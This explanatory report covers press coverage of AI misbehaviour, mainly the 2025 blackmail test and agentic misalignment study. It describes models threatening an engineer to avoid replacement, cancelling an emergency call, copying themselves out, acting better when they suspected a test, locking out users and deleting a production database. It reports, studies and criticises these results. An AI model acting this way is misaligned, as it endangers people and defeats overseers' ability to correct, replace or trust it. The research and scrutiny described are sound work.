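# Press coverage of AI misbehaviour and its role in accountability

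## What counts as press coverage of AI misbehaviour, and where do the stories come from?

Press coverage of AI misbehaviour is news reporting about AI systems that harm, deceive or threaten someone in ways their developer or user did not want. Some of this behaviour occurs in laboratory tests and some in ordinary use. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a new model's tests and risks), and news outlets picked out one test in which the model Claude threatened to expose an engineer's affair. Anyone could check the coverage against the card. That August, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document whose rules allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The rules would probably have stayed inside the company if Reuters had not obtained the document.

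### Four origins of a story

When a story starts from a developer's own test, readers can usually check the reporting against the system card, which describes the scenario. Researchers build such scenarios to see whether a behaviour can occur at all, so the rate of this "elicited behaviour" in a test is not its rate in ordinary use. Readers cannot check the choice of tests, because the developer decides which to run and which to publish. Comparing companies is also hard. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), looked for published results on nine safety and responsibility benchmarks across seven leading models. It found results on more than two benchmarks for only one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

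Outside researchers mostly test products that the public can use, so other people can repeat their work. In June 2026, a team from New York University and Northeastern University reported that over half of the child-safety features it examined on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube did not work as advertised. The study appears in the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news tracker run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly high-income countries. Parents could test the same features themselves until the platforms change them. But outside researchers can see only what a product does, so they have to infer why it does it.

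Investigations rely on documents, data or people that the reporter found, and readers depend on the outlet most for this kind of story. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, describes a Reuters report on other internal Meta documents, in which the company projected that 10% of its revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta replied that the figure was rough and that the documents gave a selective view. Readers can settle that dispute only by seeing the documents, and outlets often withhold documents to protect their sources.

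When AI systems misbehave in use, how much outsiders can see varies widely. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, produced posts praising Adolf Hitler, and screenshots spread within hours. By contrast, when a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS while working on something else, newspaper readers had little evidence beyond the accounts of those involved. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists that case among seven similar failures. Often the harm is clear but the tool behind it is unidentified. Booth found that more than a third of incident reports since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer.

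A story can also have more than one of these origins. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had intercepted a large cyberattack whose perpetrators used its Claude Code assistant. The incident happened while the product was in use, but the public learned of it from the developer.

### Accountability, agenda setting and framing

A company or official is accountable when it must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Any of those parts can be missing. In late December 2025, an xAI update let Grok's users make sexualised images of real women and minors, at an estimated rate of 6,700 an hour. According to Booth, xAI announced limits on the image tools, which is a weak explanation. Britain's media watchdog began to judge the company's conduct by opening an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia imposed a consequence by blocking the chatbot. Journalists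 can press for an explanation and publish their own judgement. They cannot block a chatbot or fine its maker, so they depend on governments, courts, customers or investors to impose consequences.

Companies rarely seem to go on record about AI incidents, even to explain them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of news reports about AI harms, and found that editors had tagged a formal response in 48. This is probably an undercount, because editors can only tag responses that reach them and only began doing so in 2023. The paper found no pattern of companies responding more readily when the system's developer was widely known. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses, while deepfake cases with no known developer drew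 the greatest demand for legislation.

Agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people and governments think important. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how often the press covered different kinds of AI harm. The team collected 42,853 English-language articles, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national outlets in 27 countries, and used a language model to summarise the harms in them. Societal risks appeared most often, followed by legal and rights-related risks, while existential and environmental risks appeared least. If agenda setting works as communication scholars describe it, readers of these outlets would come to rank the dangers of AI in roughly that order, but the study examined only articles, so it can't show whether they do. The team was also unable to retrieve about three-quarters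 of the articles it had selected because of paywalls and dead links.

Framing is the choice of which causes, actors and remedies a report emphasises. Grok's posts of July 2025 appeared shortly after an update that had relaxed its safety filters. xAI described a failure of content controls, which suggests better filters as the remedy. According to Stanford HAI, critics said the decision to weaken the guardrails had made the harm predictable, which suggests that the people who made that decision were responsible. A reporter could write an accurate story with either framing. Omissions in scam stories raise a similar problem. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that Meta gets the blame when a scam circulates on Facebook, while no one reports which tool the scammers used to make it.

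### Algorithmic accountability reporting and COMPAS

Journalists were investigating software well before chatbots. By 2014 Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism, had named the practice algorithmic accountability reporting. A reporter works out how an automated system treats people, often by comparing its inputs with its outputs, and then asks its owners to answer for the result. Allaham and colleagues note that the wider idea of algorithmic accountability grew out of investigations in the news media, and cite the reporting on the Dutch child-benefit scandal and the investigation of COMPAS in the United States.

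COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrest records. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants had received a high-risk label far more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race.

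Both statements can be true at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and police later rearrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. The tool flags 50 people in A, 30 of whom are rearrested, and 20 people in B, 12 of whom are rearrested. A flagged person therefore has a 60% chance of rearrest in either group. But the tool also flags 20 of the 50 people in A who are not rearrested, or 40%, and 8 of the 80 such people in B, or 10%. Whenever rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score that satisfies Northpointe's test will tend to fail ProPublica's. ProPublica released its data and analysis, so critics could rework the figures, which few readers of a story about a leaked document can do.

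### How two trackers count the news

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, modelled it on aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form. Human editors review it and file all reports of the same event under one number, so an event with 58 articles counts once. According to the database's history page, a research assistant gathered many of the first records by following up lists of links and reading the first three pages of Google results. The page describes the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all known ones. The aviation model has not carried over fully, because air-crash investigators can examine the wreckage, while the database's editors work from press articles. Richards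 and colleagues point out that these articles rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake.

The OECD's tracker does the job by machine. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
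2. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, and merges events that look alike.

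The OECD does not verify the underlying stories, and some are sorted imprecisely. In June 2026 the monitor listed as hazards a camera system that helps German lifeguards spot drowning swimmers and a student project in Mexico to predict forest fires. The monitor is also likely to record articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it may count a long-running story twice.

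Both trackers show a steep rise. Stanford HAI reports fewer than 100 incidents a year in the AI Incident Database until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, though it cautions that editors keep revising past years. The OECD's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, against a six-month average of 326, and by the end of June its monitor held about 16,100 incidents and hazards. Both counts include more than AI misbehaviour in the narrow sense. Of the 109 records that the AI Incident Database added from February to April 2026, Atherton put 22 under synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud, where a person uses a working tool to cheat someone. Seven concerned agents and workflow software that went wrong in use.

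### Why more reports need not mean more incidents

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes three filters that a harm must pass before it becomes a record: someone must recognise it as an AI failure, someone must report it, and a database must pick up the report. If N harms occur, and a, r and c are the shares that pass each filter, the database ends up with N × a × r × c records. If each share rises from 50% to 60%, the number of records grows by 73% even though the number of harms stays the same.

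The shares have probably changed. Atherton told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. But attention can also fade as AI becomes routine, so that failures that would once have made news go unreported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, suggests that this is probably the larger effect by now. If so, the real rise could be larger than the recorded one. The data don't show which effect is larger.

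The count also depends on how much the archivists collect. Many of the 109 records from early 2026 describe older events, because Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for cases the database had missed. One concerns a manipulated video of the footballer Luka Modrić from 2023. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student project by Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), attributes a dip in 2022 to gaps in data collection.

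Rising incident counts may also reflect growth in use. If incidents doubled while use tripled, each use would have become safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies an approach from epidemiology. It divides incidents by exposure, corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate a change in risk from a burst of public interest. The OECD uses a cruder denominator, the volume of AI news. Its website states that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the same OECD monitor, described the share as stable. In both accounts, the share has not risen with the raw count. This is weak evidence of improved safety, though, because a flood of product announcements would lower the share just as safer products would.

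The mix of subjects also changes over time, which the total does not show. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and some decline. Coverage of a theme may decline because the harm has become rarer or because editors have lost interest in it.

Some harms get almost no press coverage. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news favours cases that are novel, emotive or deadly, so technical cases, including most of those in which an AI system covertly works against its user, tend to go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes a similar point about dependence on a chatbot, which builds up slowly and rarely produces a single event to report. The classification framework's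 example of a harm likely to be missed is a credit-scoring model that marks down people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

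## How did a laboratory test of blackmail become world news?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, together with a system card of about 120 pages. The blackmail test takes up roughly half a page, but it was making headlines by the next morning, and guests on American business television were still arguing about it in 2026. A second, larger study followed in June 2025 and produced a different number, which readers could easily mistake for an update of the first.

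### The test in the system card

The test was part of what Anthropic called an alignment assessment, which looked for signs that a model deceives people, hides goals or works against its developer. Anthropic had not run such a broad one before. Its researchers told Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to planted emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), the researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

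In looser versions of the scenario, Claude tended to plead its case by ethical means, such as emailing the decision-makers. The researchers wanted to see whether it could behave more extremely, so they removed those options and left it to either blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

Claude often threatened to reveal the affair. The one rate Anthropic published was 84% of "rollouts", or separate runs of the same scenario, when the emails described the new system as more capable than Claude but sharing its values. Claude resorted to blackmail even more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic did not publish that rate. Earlier Claude models also made threats, at lower rates.

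Anthropic did not state how many runs the 84% figure was based on. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way with 50 runs and about two with 1,000. The company also did not print an example of a threat, although it printed transcripts for the neighbouring findings, in which the model tried to copy itself to outside servers or carried on after apparently succeeding.

Anthropic concluded that its findings as a whole did not amount to a major new risk. It wrote that extreme actions of this kind were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. It added that they did not seem to reflect how the model tends to behave in ordinary use. The model nearly always described its actions openly.

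### Sixteen models at a fictional company

On 20 June 2025, researchers from Anthropic, University College London, the Canadian institute Mila and the research training programme MATS published a follow-up study of what they called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent chooses harmful acts to protect its goal or its continued operation. They tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave each model a mission, put that mission under threat and gave the model an opportunity to remove the threat by blackmail.

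In this version, the company was called Summit Bridge and the executive with the secret was named Kyle. *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, a press account of the study, reports that Claude, in its written reasoning, chose wording that "subtly implies knowledge of the affair without explicit threats", and that it gave Kyle a deadline of seven minutes.

Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%. According to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, another press account, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the threat in 80% of runs and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. Some models made it far less often. The researchers left two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, out of the main results because they "frequently misunderstood the prompt scenario". This was reasonable, since a model's response to a situation it has misread is little evidence of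 what it would do if it understood. But readers who saw only the main results did not learn how those two models had behaved.

The team then changed one element at a time to see what drove the behaviour:

- When the replacement system had the same goals as the current one, blackmail became less common but did not stop. The threat of replacement was therefore enough to produce some of it, without any conflict over goals.
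- When the harmful option was corporate espionage instead of blackmail, some models took it more often.
- In the most extreme version, an executive was in mortal danger and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* quotes a model's written reasoning, which called the cancellation a "clear strategic necessity".
- When the researchers added written instructions not to jeopardise human safety, the rates of blackmail and espionage fell but did not reach zero.

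*Agentic Misalignment* also describes an experiment in which Claude was asked to judge whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. As the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. This may mean that test results understate the danger, because suspicion of a test holds the model back. But the model's statement that a situation is real may also be part of the story it is continuing, in which case the result would reveal little about behaviour outside the laboratory.

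The researchers acknowledged several limits. They had left the model no easy way out so that any misbehaviour would take a single form, which they could count and compare across models. They had also placed the important facts close together, which may have created what they called a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown early in a play must later go off. A model trained on millions of stories may treat an affair in the emails as something it is supposed to use.

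### Why 84% and 96% do not measure the same thing

| | System card, May 2025 | Agentic misalignment study, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4, compared in general terms with earlier Claude models | 16 models from several developers |
| Target of the threat | An engineer | An executive |
| Replacement system, for the main figure | Shares the model's values | Has different goals |
| Published blackmail rate | 84% | Up to 96% |

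The 84% blackmail rate reported in May and the 96% reported in June are for the same Claude model, though a reader who saw both might conclude that Claude had become more dangerous in four weeks. The scenarios differed, particularly in the motive. In the test reported in May, the emails assured Claude that its successor would share its values, whereas in the test reported in June the successor would pursue something else. Both experiments found more blackmail when goals conflicted, so we would expect a higher rate in June, though other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

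Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. If one real task in a million put a model in a position like the one in the May test, and the model made threats in 84% of those cases, as it did there, it would make fewer than one threat per million tasks. That could still affect many people if enough of them used the model. The test did not measure how often real tasks create such a position, which is why Anthropic could report a rate of 84% and also call the behaviour rare.

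Both experiments show, more narrowly, that Claude could find compromising information in a set of emails, connect it with a person's power over its future and write a usable threat, and that its safety training did not reliably prevent this. Before May 2025, someone could have doubted that a commercial model would do this without being told to blackmail anyone. Models from other companies did the same in the June study, so the cause is unlikely to have been something peculiar to Anthropic's training.

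### From the system card to the headlines

On the day of the release, Anthropic was holding a conference for software developers, where reporters could question its executives in person. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes two of them. Jan Leike, who leads the company's safety work, said "we ended up in a really good spot" with the model, but that behaviour like this showed why thorough testing was needed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said at another session that once models became powerful enough to threaten humanity, testing would not be enough and developers would have to fully understand how their models work. He did not think current models had reached that point.

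The first headlines followed within hours:

- **Friday 23 May, 7:42 a.m. in New York.** The news site Semafor ran an item in its newsletter under the headline *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025).
- **The same day, 11:15 a.m.** Fortune (2025) reported that the model "often turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down in a fictional test". The article also mentioned the prompt to consider the long term.
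- **The same day.** Axios published its report from the conference.
- **Sunday 25 May.** Willison posted notes on the system card and quoted the blackmail passage at length, so that his readers could see Anthropic's own wording.

The outlets said that the scenario was invented, though some articles left out that it gave the model only two options. Axios also reported the blackmail alongside a finding by Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic had hired to test an early version of the model. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived more than any frontier model it had studied, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the early version following harmful instructions far too readily, and reported that it had since largely corrected that fault. It had no results from the same tests on the final model.

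Editors could have led with other findings. Many of those that most concerned Anthropic were about how readily early versions of the model obeyed harmful system prompts. Those versions would plan terrorist attacks when told to, in part because the company had accidentally left a dataset out of the training. In other tests, Claude caught its users in serious wrongdoing, locked them out of their systems and sent mass emails to journalists and the police. Fortune did report the obedience to harmful prompts, but put it after the blackmail.

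The blackmail story appealed to people partly because it has a percentage, a victim with a secret and a crime that needs no technical explanation. Willison called it one of the most entertaining details in the card. The other findings were harder to retell. Explaining obedience to harmful system prompts, for example, means first explaining what a system prompt is.

The June study revived the story and extended it to other companies' models. Anthropic stressed that the problem was not unique to its own models, and the press took this up. On Monday 23 June, Fortune covered the study in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), which put the highest figure in the headline. The "up to" is accurate, but a reader could mistake 96% for a typical result, even though the rates for GPT-4.1 and R1 were 80% and 79%.

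Commentators on law and policy soon cited the study too. Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, presented it as evidence of "rogue AI", a danger that most people had regarded as science fiction. He wrote that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt blackmail, espionage "and even murder" to avoid replacement. This summary treats the results of several scenarios, in which models misbehaved at different rates, as evidence of a single disposition. The word "willing" also suggests a settled readiness that the tests did not measure.

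The story returned in 2026 without any new case of blackmail. On *Mornings with Maria*, a Fox Business programme, the company director Betsy Atkins said that every model in the study had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", although in both blackmail scenarios the researchers had given the model the emails. Then in May, Anthropic published an explanation of why Claude had behaved this way and how it had trained the behaviour out. The Next Web (2026) covered this on 11 May, and two days later Fortune (2026) reported on Elon Musk's offer to take some of the blame.

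### A result for policymakers

Anthropic's publications describe the experiments as research into what models might do. A member of the company's alignment-science team later gave a further reason to Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a staff writer at The New Yorker. The researcher said the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk before. Willison (2026) posted the remark on 16 March.

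Willison did not name the article that the remark came from. Lewis-Kraus had recently published a long piece in the magazine, "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either", and Texas Public Radio (2026) introduced him in an interview as having spent months inside the company. Willison's post omits the question that prompted the remark and its surrounding context, so readers can't tell whether the researcher meant the May test, the June study or both, or whether the rest of the team would have put it the same way. The remark also dates from after the coverage, when it was clear how well the scenario had worked on an audience.

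Even so, the remark suggests that the headlines were no accident, since at least one person on the team regarded a memorable story as the purpose of the work. That does not make the result false, because the testers' hopes don't change whether a model wrote the threat. But wanting vivid results can influence which scenarios researchers build, how long they keep adjusting them and which findings they put forward. A scenario about a billing dispute might have tested the same weakness and attracted no attention.

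There is also a reasonable case for the approach. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI systems might resist shutdown, but the argument sounded abstract to outsiders. A concrete demonstration gives legislators something to ask companies about. This works only if people also learn how the researchers obtained the result, and those details do little to make a story memorable.

### Sacks and the 200 prompts

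The most prominent attack came from David Sacks, a co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, who answered Atkins on the same programme. He claimed that the study's creators "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the result they wanted, according to Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*. Sacks had already criticised Anthropic in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening officials into rules that would suit it.

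Sacks gave no source for the number in the remarks that Fox Business published, and the researchers do not seem to have released a count to check it against. The closest figure in the system card is in a footnote, where Anthropic mentions "dozens of task variants, and dozens of hours of human review" across several evaluations of self-preservation, but task variants are not the same as successive drafts of one prompt. More importantly, the card does confirm that the researchers deliberately shaped the scenario to bring the behaviour out.

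If the figure is right, it affects what the test shows about how easily blackmail appears, but not whether the model can be led to do it. If a team wrote 200 prompts and only one produced blackmail, in 84% of runs, the average over all the prompts would be 0.42%. A newspaper that reported only that prompt would mislead readers about how easily the behaviour appears, even though its number was accurate. But the team would still have found conditions in which the model blackmails most of the time, and someone who wanted to misuse or provoke the model could search in the same way. Researchers also revise prompts for innocent reasons, such as to clarify a scenario that models misread, as two OpenAI models misread the June one.

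*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends tests of this kind even if they take "hundreds of iterations of prompts". It argues that their purpose is to learn whether a behaviour exists and under what framings it appears, not how a model typically behaves. The essay also proposes recording how long skilled people need to elicit a behaviour, which would help with the dispute over the 200 prompts. Anthropic had earlier taken a similar approach when it paid outsiders to try to extract dangerous weapons information from its models. A published count of failed attempts would then be a result in its own right, because it would show how hard the behaviour was to elicit.

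Sacks also argued that "blackmail was really the only logical result" of the setup, and that the model was following instructions. His first claim is partly right. Anthropic wrote that the model's only options were blackmail and acceptance, and the prompt told it to think about its goals, which acceptance would have sacrificed. But acceptance was still available, and Claude did not blackmail anyone in about one run in six. The experiment was meant to test whether a model would give up its goal when it could keep it only by harming someone, so the scenario could not include a harmless way to keep the goal.

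The claim about instructions is weaker, because no one told the model to threaten the engineer. In the June study, some models still made threats after the researchers had told them not to endanger people, which a tendency to follow instructions would not explain. Sacks added that no one had seen such behaviour outside the laboratory in the year since, which is a separate question from how the test was designed.

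Replying to critics online, one of the company's researchers behind the scenario called it an existence proof and agreed that it exploits a language model's tendency to continue a situation as the context implies. The researcher also wrote that most current models behave well on most normal prompts.

### *Lessons from a Chimp*

The most careful criticism came from scientists who also take the risk seriously. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

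Those attempts produced famous anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and for a time many researchers believed that apes were close to mastering language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it, and that many of Nim's apparent sentences were signs he repeated until he got food. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

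Summerfield and colleagues say that much of the work on scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theory and exaggerates its interpretations. They add that not every criticism applies to every paper. The criticism about anecdotes, for example, fits an older case better than it fits the blackmail studies. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and The New York Times retold the story. Retellings often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the web browsing. The blackmail studies reported how often models resorted to blackmail, and the June team also compared conditions and released its code.

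The paper's main objection to the blackmail study concerns the difference between capability, which is what a system is able to do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do without being told. The paper accepts that the scenario shows models can produce harmful, unethical behaviour, but argues that it reveals little about propensity, because no one knows whether the behaviour would appear in a less contrived setting. The experimenters had acknowledged in the study's supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

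The paper also suggests that the story built around a test strongly affects how people interpret the result. No one is alarmed if a model told to recommend one dessert wavers after learning that another is better. But when a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting itself down, people treat the same pattern as evidence of a will to survive. Comparing such cases would show how much of a result comes from conflicting instructions in general. The comparison would not fully dismiss the blackmail result, since a threat against a person is harmful however the model came to write it, but it might change the explanation.

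The remaining objection is to the language of the June paper, which described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one, and whose performance does not predict what he will do offstage. The Next Web replies that Kyle receives the same email whether the model meant it or was playing a part. The motive makes no difference to the victim, but it matters a great deal for predicting how often blackmail will happen, because a model that plays whatever role its context suggests will be dangerous mainly in contexts that read like a thriller.

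Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. That score is as hard to interpret as the original 84%. The May system card warned that a model may recognise that a scenario is fictional and act differently from how it would in a real one, and few test scenarios are now as widely known as this one. The new training may have removed the behaviour, or the models may have learned to recognise the scenario. Researchers would need an unpublished scenario to tell which.

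## How accurate are the reports, and where do errors enter?

Early articles about the blackmail test were mostly accurate in the body and less so in the headline. People who read the full article usually learned that the company was fictional and that Claude had only two options, but the headlines rarely included either fact. Larger errors came later, when outlets rewrote old stories and attached figures to the wrong experiment.

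### Six reports of one test

To understand the result, readers mainly need to know that the setting was fictional, that the researchers had left the model a choice between blackmail and being replaced, and that the 84% blackmail rate came from a version in which the replacement model shared Claude's values.

Of six early articles, only Semafor's mentioned a simulation in the headline. Fortune's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported the threat as a past event. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* used the present tense, which made the result of one test sound like a habit. Entrepreneur magazine's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) turned the result into a prediction about the reader. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that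 the model can blackmail developers "and isn't afraid to use it". *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* (Shein, 2025), from the trade site eWeek, had the plainest opening, which described "simulated blackmail behavior" in "a fictional scenario".

| Article | Where it says the setting was invented | Where it says there were only two options | How it gives the rate |
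|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | Headline | Nowhere | No figure |
| Nolan | Summary above the text | Third paragraph | "Most" scenarios |
| BBC | Body, though the opening mentions testing | Body | "Often" |
| Shibu | Body, though the summary mentions a test | Subheading | 84%, without the successor's values |
| Fox Business | Subheading | Body | 84%, with the successor's values |
| Shein | Opening paragraph | Body | 84%, with the successor's values |

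Shibu's article has the most misleading headline of the six but one of the best subheadings, which gives both options and the 84% rate. Editors often write reporters' headlines, which may explain the mismatch. The rate applies to a model that has learned a secret about the engineer replacing it and has no other way to stay in use. The headline extends this to "you", although almost no user is in that engineer's position, and closing a chat does not retire the model.

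Axios made a subtler mistake when it wrote that Claude "did start with less drastic efforts". Those efforts were polite emails from looser versions of the scenario, not from the one that produced the blackmail. Axios seems to have combined the two into one story in which Claude pleads, fails and only then makes a threat.

### How the 96% figure moved

Reports began to confuse the May 2025 test with the June study almost at once. Fortune (2025), reporting on the June study, described the setup of the May test, including the engineer and the system card. The bigger mix-ups came a year later, when Anthropic explained how it had trained the behaviour out. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* states that earlier models would sometimes resort to blackmail "up to 96% of the time (Opus 4)". The sentence is accurate, but it omits that the figure comes from one scenario in the June study.

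The Jerusalem Post then reported that, in "pre-release evaluations", Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail and other misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The 96% comes from the June study, which Anthropic published a month after it released the model. The figure is also a share of runs, not of scenarios. A model that made threats in only one of ten scenarios, but in 96% of that scenario's runs, would have misbehaved in 10% of the scenarios. The Insider's Russian-language report, *AI-модель Claude пыталась шантажировать разработчиков, обучившись на научной фантастике*, also tied the 96% to checks before release.

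NDTV's *Why Did Claude AI Try To Blackmail An Executive?* made a different mistake. The Indian broadcaster put Opus 4's blackmail rate at around 96% and reported that retraining had lowered it to around 3%. But the 3% belongs to another model, Claude Sonnet 4, and is an average over three tests, only one of which measured blackmail. Retraining lowered that average from 22%, a reduction by a factor of about seven, while NDTV's figures imply a factor of 32. This error makes Anthropic look better, so mistakes in this story do not always make AI look more dangerous.

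Even when an article is careful, its summary can introduce an error. Bölling's *Anthropic finds answer*, a report for the German technology site heise, distinguished the two studies in the text, but according to the summary above it, Claude had threatened blackmail "in 96 percent of tests". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) avoided the problem by stating that the figure "is not a real-world prevalence rate".

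### From the researchers' words to a viral clip

Some of the alarming language came from the researchers. Anthropic's system card used the phrase "opportunistic blackmail", which the technology writer Belshaw quoted in the title of *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*. Belshaw also quoted the card's statement that such behaviours do not seem to reflect a tendency "present in ordinary contexts". Every reporter could have quoted both phrases, but the second is harder to fit into a headline.

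Announcements also introduced errors. On the social network X, the Anthropic researcher Aengus Lynch wrote that his team saw blackmail in all frontier models, "regardless of what goals they're given". The BBC and Entrepreneur both quoted this about four weeks before the study came out in June, so neither could check it. The study found blackmail in several companies' models, but they blackmailed less often when the model replacing them had the same goals. A reader could easily have taken Lynch to mean that goals made no difference.

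Rewriting can then change a claim by changing a single verb. The BBC wrote that the model "was capable of" extreme actions if it thought its "self-preservation" was threatened. Newsmax wrote in *New AI Model Blackmailed Engineers to Stay Online* (2025) that the model "would resort to" them. The two passages contain the same four quotations from Anthropic in the same order, so Newsmax probably reworked the BBC's article or drew on a common source. Newsmax's headline also turned one fictional engineer into several apparently real ones. A Washington radio station's website carried a shortened version of the Newsmax article that left out the restriction to two options.

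In May 2026, a report for the British channel GB News similarly changed what an adjective described. Anthropic had blamed the behaviour on internet text "that portrays AI as evil", but *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (Siddell, 2026) said the model itself had become evil "from reading too much science fiction". The article did not mention a fictional company until its third paragraph.

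Public figures can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's head of UK policy, spoke at the Sydney Dialogue conference in 2025. According to The Hans India's *Claude AI's Shutdown Simulation Sparks Fresh Concerns Over AI Safety*, the host asked her whether Claude had been "ready to kill someone". She said yes and called it a "massive concern". A clip of the exchange spread on X in February 2026, and NDTV quoted the host's words in its headline, *This AI Model "Was Ready To Kill Someone"*. NDTV also wrote that Claude had been "planning the murder of an engineer".

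McGregor's answer was based on a real result but left out the scenario. Willison noted that when the June study put an executive in mortal danger, all but three of the models with reported results cancelled the emergency call in at least half of 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the three exceptions, never cancelled it. A reporter who quoted a company official accurately could believe the claim was well supported, but asking McGregor which experiment she meant would have supplied most of the missing information.

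### How much exaggeration starts before the newsroom?

The best evidence on this comes from health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011. They compared each release with the peer-reviewed paper behind it and with 668 news stories that followed. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did, and looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

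| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news when the release exaggerated | Share of news when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

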